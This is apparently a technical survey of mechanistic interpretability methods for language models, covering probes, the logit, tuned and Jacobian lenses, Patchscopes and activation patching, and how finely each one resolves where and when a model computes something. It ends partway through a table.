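# Temporal, spatial and causal resolution of methods for sampling the internals of language models

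## What there is to sample inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Along the way, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a model does from these numbers, and its main methods all sample them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, so that researchers can measure how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks an activation into learned features. Each method separates some parts of the computation and groups others together, which limits what researchers can conclude about where in the network, and at what stage of a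 run, the model computes something.

### One forward pass

Most of this research concerns decoder-only transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Llama 3.1 8B is convenient to study because Meta publishes its weights, which lets anyone run the model and record its internal values.

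A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The smallest step along a text can therefore be less than a word, and token boundaries need not match linguistic ones. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B. At each position, this vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector to which every later block adds its output.

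The stream passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Leaving aside a rescaling step, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole update in one line, for layer *l* and position *i*:

*h*(*l*, *i*) = *h*(*l* − 1, *i*) + *a*(*l*, *i*) + *f*(*l*, *i*)

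Here *h* is the state of the residual stream, *a* the output of the attention block and *f* the output of the MLP. Blocks only add to the stream, so a block can remove earlier information only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports hints that some heads and neurons do this.

The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one, which produces a set of weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and an output matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the causal mask lets position *i* attend only to positions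 *j* ≤ *i*. Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights determine where a head moves information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves. Attention weights alone therefore do not show what information a head moves.

The MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the residual stream at that position into 14,336 hidden values (its neurons) through a nonlinear function, then projects the result back down to 4,096 numbers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers or at different positions.

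After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The next token is either the most probable one or, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes, a random draw from the probability distribution computed from these scores. The software around the model appends this token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends.

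### Time within a run

A *site* is one place in one run where a researcher can read or replace an activation. Researchers identify a site by its layer, token position and component (such as the residual stream, a head or an MLP neuron). Layer and position also give some information about time, which here means order within a single run of a trained model, not how abilities appear over the course of training.

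For a given text, one site can affect another only if the second is deeper in the model and at the same or a later position. It must be deeper because each layer takes its input from the layers below it, and it cannot be at an earlier position because of the causal mask. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's computation graph as a causal graph in which the source of an edge must come before its destination. In a transformer, this order depends on both depth and position, so it is a partial order, in which some pairs of sites have an earlier and a later member and others do not.

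In a 32-layer language model, the residual stream at layer 20 on the fifth token and at layer 10 on the twelfth have no inherent order, because neither can influence the other. Layer 20 cannot feed back into layer 10, and the twelfth token cannot affect the fifth. The hardware computes the two in some sequence, but that sequence is chosen for convenience. A processor that takes in the whole prompt at once finishes layer 10 for every token before it starts layer 20. If it takes in the prompt token by token, the fifth token goes through all 32 layers before the twelfth starts. The activations are the same either way, apart from rounding.

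A 20-token prompt gives 640 residual-stream states, one after each of 32 layers at each of 20 positions. In 100,320 of the 204,480 pairs of these states, or 49%, neither state can affect the other. The layer-32 states at the first 19 positions also cannot affect the prediction of token 21, because there is no later layer where attention could move their information to position 20.

*Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) develops the idea for positions alone and for attention masks of any shape. In its ordering, one position precedes another if information from the first can reach the second through enough layers. Positions that can reach each other are grouped into one class. With the ordinary causal mask, every token reaches all later ones, so the positions are ordered from left to right. With bidirectional attention, all positions would fall into a single class, so position would give no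 order.

During generation, the model's output feeds back into its input. The final-layer state at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token, and the chosen token enters at the bottom of the layer stack at the next position. A deep site can therefore affect a shallow site at a later position, but only through the choice of one token from about 128,000, which carries at most 17 bits. Any information beyond that must pass through attention, which always delivers it to a deeper site than the one it came from.

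### Grain and the three resolutions

The *grain* of a method is the smallest unit it treats separately, such as a layer, a head, a direction in a vector or a span of tokens. *Spatial resolution* is how finely the method separates parts of the network. *Temporal resolution* is how finely it separates steps of a run, along depth or token position. Layer number is both spatial and temporal, since a layer is a part of the network and also acts at one depth. Token position is only temporal, because each layer applies the same weights to every token. A probe trained on the average of the layer-10 states over a whole prompt can link a property to layer 10 but not to the token where it arose.

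*Causal resolution* is how specific a causal claim the method supports. A probe on its own supports no causal claim. Patching the layer-10 state on the fifth token measures that state's total effect through all later heads and MLPs. Finer experiments isolate the effect along one path, such as from one head to a later head. The most specific claim concerns a single variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Testing it requires changing that variable without altering anything else the state's 4,096 numbers encode.

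The number of candidate sites depends heavily on spatial grain. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of the 8B model, and *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists matching dimensions for Llama 3.1 8B. The arithmetic for a 20-token prompt is as follows.

| Grain | Per token position | For 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream state after each layer | 32 | 640 |
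| Output of each attention head | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Value of each MLP neuron | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | 9,175,040 |

These counts depend on convention. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses a separate symbol for the stream between the attention block and the MLP, and including those states raises the count from 640 to 1,280. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports 33 layers for the same model, evidently counting the embeddings as a layer, and 4,096 "neurons" per layer, which must be the coordinates of the residual stream. Heads are not fully separate either, because the 32 heads in a layer share 8 sets of keys and values. Changing one key vector therefore alters four heads, and *Weight Patching* (2026) had to adapt its head-level interventions to this arrangement.

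The table also lists only units that come with the architecture. An earlier version of the survey on mediators, by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), extends to sets of neurons and to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A vector of *n* neurons has 2^*n* subsets, a number with more than 4,300 digits for one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and infinitely many possible directions. Researchers cannot try them all, so they have to train something to find the interesting ones. Directions are still worth looking for, because Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, together with all the matrices that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour, which leaves no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

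### The ladder of claims

Causal resolution describes what an experiment isolates. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to address the related question of what kind of claim the experiment supports. The rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next.

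The running example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. Suppose an activation predicts whether the model will refuse. This association shows that refusal is *readable* at that layer, meaning that a stated decoder can recover it. It does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses the information. Now suppose a researcher replaces the activation and the refusal rate changes. This shows that the activation is *used*, meaning that it affects the output under the test conditions. It does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, and the result may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's training to refuse). A counterfactual claim is about one particular run, such as the claim that a certain change to the activation would have made the model refuse a harmful request it had answered.

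The difficulty of reaching that last rung seems to me less settled than the ladder implies.

Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching supports claims about interventions but not counterfactuals, because a counterfactual needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed while one thing changes. A transformer does come with such a model. Mueller and colleagues describe its computation graph as, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output, and once the prompt and weights are given, only the draw of the next token is random. Rerunning the same prompt with a different value for a raw activation therefore appears to answer the counterfactual question about that activation. Claims about a concept such as refusal are harder to test, because the graph does not show which change to 4,096 numbers would alter that concept and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues list as an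 open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

They also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of papers is stronger than the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and a panel of seven language models repeated the classification. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The share was higher in papers on circuit discovery (64% on average) than in applied work (35%). The codebook is strict, though, and counts both "encodes" and "may encode" as counterfactual claims. The figure drops to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The annotators agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The figure is a rough measure of wording, and the researchers warn against citing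 it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

### Exact recordings, inexact conclusions

Neuroscientists' instruments limit how precisely they can tell where and when a brain computes something. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which lags behind neural activity, and it blurs together all the cells in a small block of tissue. EEG follows fast electrical changes, but from outside the skull, where signals from many regions mix. Researchers who have a language model's weights don't face these limits. They can record all 9.2 million neuron values from the 20-token prompt, which take up about 18 megabytes at the precision in Llama's configuration, and they can repeat the run and overwrite any value. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this level of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems".

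The remaining limits come from the analysis. Sharkey and colleagues stress that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts. Single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things, so even a perfect recording of a neuron may capture the wrong unit. A decoder such as a linear probe can miss a property that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers disable one attention head, others sometimes compensate. The measured effect then understates what the head normally does. Averaging can also hide an effect. If a head raises the probability of the right answer on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero.

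## Reading without intervening: probes and vocabulary decoding

The simplest way to study activations is to record and decode them, leaving the run unchanged. A probe decodes an activation into labels that a researcher chose in advance, such as whether an addition involves a carry. Vocabulary decoding turns an activation into a ranking of the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Researchers can apply either method at any site, so the spatial and temporal resolution can be very fine. Neither method has any causal resolution on its own. The layer at which something first appears also depends on the decoder as well as on the model.

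### Linear probes and onset layers

A linear probe takes the activation *h* at one site and computes a score for each possible label. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, writes the probe for layer *l* as:

*o*(*l*) = *W*(*l*) *h*(*l*) + *b*(*l*)

The matrix *W* has one row of weights per label, and *b* has one constant per label. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on examples held out from training. With two labels, the probe amounts to one direction in activation space and a cut-off along it.

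A layer sweep trains a separate probe at every layer and plots accuracy against depth. The *onset layer* is the first layer where accuracy passes a chosen threshold. Yan looks for accuracy near 100%, while *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 60% on a two-way task where guessing gives 50%.

The onset layer may not be where the model works the property out. Each layer's states are a fixed function of the states below them, so the layer-20 states at all positions, taken together, cannot contain anything about the prompt that the layer-10 states lack. The embeddings of "358 + 146" already determine that the answer is 504, just as the printed question does. A powerful enough decoder with access to every position could read any property of the prompt at layer 0.

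A position can gain information from earlier tokens, because attention copies it in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the state at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. An onset at one position looks the same in the accuracy curve whether attention has just delivered the information or a block has put information that was already there into a form the decoder can use.

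Probe accuracy at layers after the onset is also ambiguous. Whatever a block writes to the residual stream at layer 5 stays there until a later block cancels it, so a probe may still read it at layer 30 even if the last component to use it is a head at layer 8. High accuracy over many layers may therefore mean only that nothing erased the property.

A property can be readable even in a model that fails at the task. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probed Google's Gemma-2-9B on a bracket-matching task and recovered nesting depth with 82.0% accuracy, although the model's own accuracy on the task was 0.0%. The model did not turn the depth information into right answers, but the information may still have had some effect.

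### The XOR example

A small example shows how far the onset depends on the probe. Suppose the layer-0 state at some position holds two bits, *a* and *b*, each in its own coordinate. A linear probe can read either bit from its coordinate. The XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, is harder. A linear probe computes a score

*s*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*

and would need this score to be positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). However,

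*s*(0, 0) + *s*(1, 1) = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* = *s*(0, 1) + *s*(1, 0)

and the same number cannot be both negative and positive. The best possible linear probe gets three of the four cases right.

Now suppose a neuron in the layer 1 MLP computes *n* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The MLP writes *n* into a third coordinate of the stream. The XOR equals *a* + *b* − 2*n*, a linear function of the new state, so a linear probe can now decode it perfectly. The sweep gives an onset at layer 1.

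A nonlinear probe, such as a small network with one hidden layer, can compute max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) itself, so it reads the XOR at layer 0. This onset is earlier than the linear probe's, even though the model is the same, because it shows only that the information needed to compute the XOR is present. The linear onset shows when the XOR becomes available to any component that takes a weighted sum of the stream, as every head and neuron does in its first step.

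It is unclear whether the model computes XOR even in layer 1. The neuron there computes *n* = *a* AND *b*, and the probe then computes XOR as *a* + *b* − 2*n*. The model might use *n* only to detect that both bits are on, and never compute XOR itself.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer. A piece's colour is, in effect, the XOR of whose piece it is and which colour is to move, so a linear colour probe that covers both players' turns has the same problem as the probe in the example.

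A researcher who had probed only for colour might have concluded that the model does not represent the board clearly, or does so only much later. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. A claim about an onset layer needs the same details, plus the type of probe.

### Checks on what a probe has found

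If a nonlinear probe can compute XOR itself, its high accuracy may be due more to the probe than to the model. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure one version of this problem. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the activations. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its 95% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech as such.

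Subtracting the control score can change the apparent timing. Word identity is usually easiest to read near the embeddings, so memorisation is easiest there too, and the subtraction tends to push the best layer deeper. The check needs a large vocabulary, though. The XOR example has only four possible inputs, and the nonlinear probe at layer 0 can fit any labelling of them. So can the linear probe at layer 1, because the four values of (*a*, *b*, *n*) do not lie in one plane. Selectivity is therefore zero for both probes and cannot help choose between them.

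Accuracy also doesn't reflect how hard a property is for the probe to learn. Minimum description length probing, introduced by Voita and Titov in 2020, corrects for this by measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender and the receiver train a probe on a small first batch of labelled examples and use its predictions to encode the next batch. They then retrain on all the batches sent so far, encode the next one, and so on. A label that the current probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, so the total is small if the probe learns the property from few examples.

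Two layers with the same final probe accuracy can have very different code lengths. A nonlinear probe decodes the XOR perfectly at both layer 0 and layer 1, but it should need fewer examples at layer 1, where a weighted sum is enough. Code length falls as the model completes more of the computation, so the researcher gets a gradual measure rather than a single onset, though it still depends on the kind of probe.

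Probe accuracy alone can also fail to distinguish layers. Reblitz-Richardson probed checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, for whether a sentence contained a morally loaded word. After about 4,000 training steps, accuracy averaged around 95% across the layers and varied little between them. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring each probe's accuracy below 0.6. Late layers needed roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, largely because their activations are about 8 times larger, so the same noise disturbs them less. Rescaling each layer reduced the ratio to about 2.

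All these methods measure readability. Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses a property, by removing it. The researcher trains a linear probe with weight vector *w*, then deletes the component of the activation along that vector:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

A new probe may still find the property in what remains, so the researcher repeats the process until a linear probe does no better than guessing. The model then continues its run from the altered activation. If this changes its predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does, later layers were using something in the removed directions.

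This supports the causal claim that something at or after this layer depends on those directions, which may also carry other, correlated information. A null result is harder to interpret. In the XOR example, amnesic probing would find no linear XOR direction to remove at layer 0, although later layers can build the XOR from the bits. Later layers may also rebuild a deleted property from what is left.

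### Pooling over tokens and choosing a threshold

Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on hidden states averaged over all tokens of a sentence, and defined onset as the first layer with accuracy of at least 0.6. Both choices affect what we can conclude about time from the result.

Averaging states over a sentence's tokens can make a property that is clear at one token seem to appear only in later layers. In one pair of test sentences, a man gives the last loaf of bread to a stranger who is either "hungry" or "wealthy". The two versions differ only in the tenth of their fourteen words. Because of the causal mask, the states at the first nine words are identical at every layer. At the embeddings, only the tenth position differs, so averaging shrinks the difference to a fourteenth of its size (if each word is one token).

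Pooling can also make a property appear at too early a layer, because averaging combines words from the whole sentence before any attention head has done so. For example, a linear probe on the averaged layer 0 embeddings can approximate whether a review has more positive than negative words, although no single site at that layer contains information about more than one word. The model itself would need attention to combine this information.

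The threshold of 0.6 is also very low for these data. A classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, without any language model, would pass it on three of the four tasks. It scores 0.86 on the loaded-word pairs, 0.80 on a sentiment task, 0.63 on "compositional" pairs such as the loaf of bread, where the moral meaning depends on context, and 0.59 on a test of grammar.

Even with random weights, OLMo-2 1B averages 0.586 on the loaded-word pairs, because different words still produce different vectors. Some of its layers evidently score above 0.6, since the noise test gives any layer that starts below 0.6 the minimum score of 0.1, and the untrained model's early layers average 1.4 on that test. By the study's own rule, the untrained model therefore has an onset layer for moral content.

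Chance adds to the problem because the test set for the compositional pairs has only 80 sentences. A probe guessing independently on each one would reach 0.6 accuracy about one time in 20, and a sweep gives it 16 attempts. The attempts aren't independent, since neighbouring layers have similar states, but the first layer to cross a low threshold is still an unreliable measure.

Reblitz-Richardson reports most onsets as training steps rather than layers, counting an onset when the average over all layers reaches 0.70. Loaded words come first, at step 1,000, followed by sentiment at 2,000, compositional pairs at 5,000 and grammar at 6,000. The word-count scores follow the same order, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that timing alone cannot distinguish richer encoding from easier vocabulary.

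A transfer test gives much better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of compositional sentence and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the words that distinguish the pairs. In the finished model, the probes scored 0.848, compared with 0.598 for word counts. Accuracy on this test passed 0.6 by step 2,000 and 0.70 by step 3,000, then levelled off around step 9,000. The evidence that the model encodes moral context is fairly good, but any single date for when it starts to do so depends on the accuracy threshold chosen.

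### The order of emergence in addition

Yan's study avoids the pooling problem by probing a single site per layer, the residual stream at the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the start of its answer. Each prompt asked for a sum, and the model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and solves 99.7% of three-digit additions.

| What the decoder recovers | Decoder | Where it appears |
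|---|---|---|
| Form of the expression (*a* + *b*, *b* + *a* or *a* + *a*, with *a* > *b*) | Linear probe | Near 100% by layer 14 on four-digit numbers, after training on two-digit ones |
| Whether there is a carry in each decimal place | Linear probe | Rises from about layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| The whole sum, within ranges such as 500–509 | Linear probe | Rises sharply around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
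| Each digit of a three-digit sum | Linear probe | High and stable after about layer 28 |
| The sum as the top-ranked token | Logit lens | First at layers 23–31, most often layer 30 |

Yan interprets this as four stages: the model recognises the structure of the problem, computes, forms an abstract representation of the digits, and prepares the output. The results support an order in which this information becomes readable at the last token. Yan says that the evidence is correlational and does not show that the model uses any of these features, or that it carries digits as people do on paper.

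The details also make the boundaries between the stages less clear. A schoolbook method needs the carries before the sum, but probes for both reach near-perfect accuracy at layer 19, so the sweep does not show that the carries come first. Accuracy on the sum stays close to the baseline up to layer 8, perhaps partly because the probes read the last token. Information about the two numbers starts at earlier tokens, and attention has to move it to the last one before a probe there can find it.

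The digit stage is the most doubtful. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe that distinguishes them at layer 19 already decodes the units digit. Yet the separate digit probes plateau only after layer 28. The abstraction that Yan proposes could explain this gap. Layer 19 may encode the 4 in 504 differently from the 4 in 914, and the model may form a common representation of "ends in 4" only later.

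But the training data also differ. The sum probes had 400 examples of every sum, while the digit probes had 1,000 problems in total, 800 of them for training. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can typically fit any labelling of 800 examples, so its accuracy on new problems depends on how prominent the digit is in the activations. With more training data, the digit probes might detect the digit several layers earlier.

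Carry accuracy also falls after its peak, noticeably so for the hundreds place, where it peaks around layers 19–20. Yan suggests that later additions to the residual stream partly obscure the earlier representation. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a block has deleted the information.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The last row of the table comes from a different kind of decoder. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. It applies the model's usual normalisation and unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ:

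*p*(*l*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*(*l*)))

(Yan's version leaves out the normalisation.) The method needs no training and no labels chosen in advance. It assumes that an intermediate layer represents words in the same directions as the final layer. This is reasonable late in the network, where few additions to the representation remain, but in earlier layers the model may hold an answer in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to unrelated tokens.

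The logit lens therefore tends to detect an answer later than the model computes it. In Yan's experiment, a trained probe could identify the sum from layer 19, whereas the logit lens, applied to the same position in the same model, first ranked it top somewhere between layers 23 and 31. During this gap of at least four layers, the model may be turning a sum it already has into a next-token prediction, so the gap does not show that the model was still adding.

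The *tuned lens* tries to correct for the change in directions. It learns a matrix *A*(*l*) and a bias vector *b*(*l*) for each layer, and applies them before the unembedding:

*q*(*l*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*A*(*l*) *h*(*l*) + *b*(*l*)))

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final next-token distribution and *q*(*l*), averaged over a large amount of text. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Training favours any cue at layer *l* that helps predict the final output, even if the model has not yet reached that output. The tuned lens can therefore show an answer at an earlier layer than the one where the model reaches it.

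Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied the tuned lens and the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage depth, from 0 to 100, so adjacent samples are about 4% of the network apart. One prompt required two steps of reasoning, first to Mars and then to its colour. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments before layer 58, then tracked both "Mars" and "red".

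Their explanation is that the tuned lens infers from early signals what kind of token is coming, then gives the most likely token of that kind. If a question asks for a planet's colour, "red" is a fair guess before the model has identified the planet. Questions whose answers are unusual colours would be a good test of this. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens hardly uses the input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its learned bias, its readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage there came from a constant that does not depend on the text.

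### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself as the decoder. It records a state from one prompt, substitutes it for the state at a placeholder token in a second run, and lets that run continue. The second prompt is designed to get the model to put the state into words. The method intervenes only in the second run, so the result is a readout of the first.

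Each Patchscope has five settings: the second prompt, the position and layer where the state goes in, the model that receives it, and an optional mapping applied to the state before it goes in. The logit lens is the special case that inserts the state unchanged at the last layer, and the tuned lens does the same after applying a learned mapping.

The researchers decoded next-token predictions with a second prompt that repeats a series of arbitrary tokens and ends in the placeholder. They tested four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upward, the method recovered the model's eventual prediction more often than either lens, by up to 98% in layers 18–22. All methods did badly in the first ten layers. The "tuned lens" in this comparison was a least-squares fit to the final-layer states, not the output-matching version described above, so the result doesn't directly apply to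 that version.

Another experiment followed how Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The researchers took the state at the last token of the name and had the model describe it. The model described a country from layers 1 to 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. This seems to show directly how attention gathers the earlier words of a name into its last token, layer by layer.

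Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information in the second run, so a successful readout does not guarantee that the original state contained everything that was read out. In one test, they inserted the state for a country into a prompt that asked for its currency. The model could have taken only the country's identity from the state and looked up the currency in the second run. They also counted an example as correct if inserting the state at any layer produced the answer within 20 tokens. Like the nonlinear probe that computes XOR itself, a Patchscope can compute part of what it reads out, so it can make a fact seem to appear earlier than the original run produced it.

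The Patchscope identified company chief executives correctly 47.8% of the time, and a linear probe only 5.0%. Some of that gap comes from a lack of training data for the probe, since half of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 training examples.

Decoding can also miss information that the model still has. When the state is inserted at a late layer, later tokens can still attend to the placeholder's own states from earlier layers. The researchers suggest this as one reason the match between generated descriptions and Wikipedia slowly declined after rising over the first five layers. If so, the decline comes from the decoder, and the model still has the information about who Diana was.

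### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a readout based on what a state tends to cause. A small change to the state at layer *l* and position *t* spreads through the later layers and shifts the final state at that position and at every later one. To a first approximation the shift is a linear function of the change, given by a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. The *Jacobian lens* averages this matrix over starting positions *t*, affected positions *t*′ and 1,000 prompts:

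*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

It then decodes a state as softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*(*l*) *h*(*l*))). If *J*(*l*) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The matrix is computed from effects rather than fitted to the output, so it isn't trained to guess the output as the tuned lens is. Because the matrix is an average, a reading gives the words that such a state generally tends to produce, not the effect the state had in this run. To find that effect, the researchers had to intervene. For example, when Claude had silently chosen soccer as its sport, they swapped the "soccer" component of its activations for a "rugby" one, and it named rugby.

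On the Mars prompt, the lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively deeper layers. In another test, Claude copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. At a single token of the copied text, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", as one would expect if the model squares first and then subtracts. In the final layers, the readout changed to the next fragment of the word Claude was copying.

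The researchers also made six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst and found almost nothing on two sets. However, the tuned lens is best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network. A researcher who wants to find when an answer forms therefore needs to decide whether to look for an intermediate thought or a settled output, because each calls for a different lens.

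The Jacobian lens averages over all later positions, so a word in its readout may be one that the model is disposed to say now or many tokens later. If a direction has opposite effects in different contexts, those effects can cancel out in the average, so the lens shows a concept late or not at all.

In the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the lens whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect it. To check, they blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and measured the resulting states without any lens. In early layers the state changed smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 it switched abruptly to one country or the other. This shift occurs near the depth where the readouts become meaningful. However, the experiment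 tested only a choice between two countries, so it does not show whether earlier layers hold other content that the lens misses.

The lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because it has only one direction per token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it appears only as "black". The researchers built a variant for longer words by averaging the states that precede each word in sample passages. This variant sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers, much as the tuned lens does.

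A concept can also be missing from the readout while the model is using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage set in the past and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. Claude's next-word prediction fit the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens at the passage's tokens only when Claude was asked about the time of the events.

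## Activation patching and the choice of what to replace

Probes and lenses show what information can be read from an activation. Activation patching replaces that activation with one from another run to test whether the model uses the information. The researcher chooses which run to patch, how much of the network to patch, how the two prompts differ and how to score the output. Each choice can change the layer or token where an effect appears.

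### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". In the clean run, the model processes this prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that site as usual. If it now answers "Paris", the site carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer.

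Most effects are partial, so researchers need a scale. A common one uses logits, the model's raw scores for each token before the softmax. The logit difference, LD, is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of a patch is:

effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and 1 means it restored LD to its clean value. For example, if LD is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. A negative effect means the component normally works against the right answer.

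The effects of different sites need not add up to 1. If the same information passes through five states in a row, restoring any one of them may give an effect of 1.

### Noising and denoising

*Denoising* copies a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the site is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two methods are not symmetric.

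Suppose the output depends on components A and B. If it needs both, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks it. If either one is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it, because the other takes over. Real models contain backup heads that behave somewhat like this second case.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the two embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising them one at a time finds only the neuron and misses the earlier copying step, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel"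 but not "Peace".

### What a patch carries with it

Suppose the researcher restores the whole residual state at "Peace" just after the layer 0 attention block. This state contains both words, so the patch brings back "Prize" even though the neuron that combines the words comes later. A strong effect from a residual state shows that the information passes through that site, but not that the model produced the answer there or that the last layer before the site contributed anything.

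| What the researcher replaces | What the patch brings in | What a strong effect supports |
|---|---|---|
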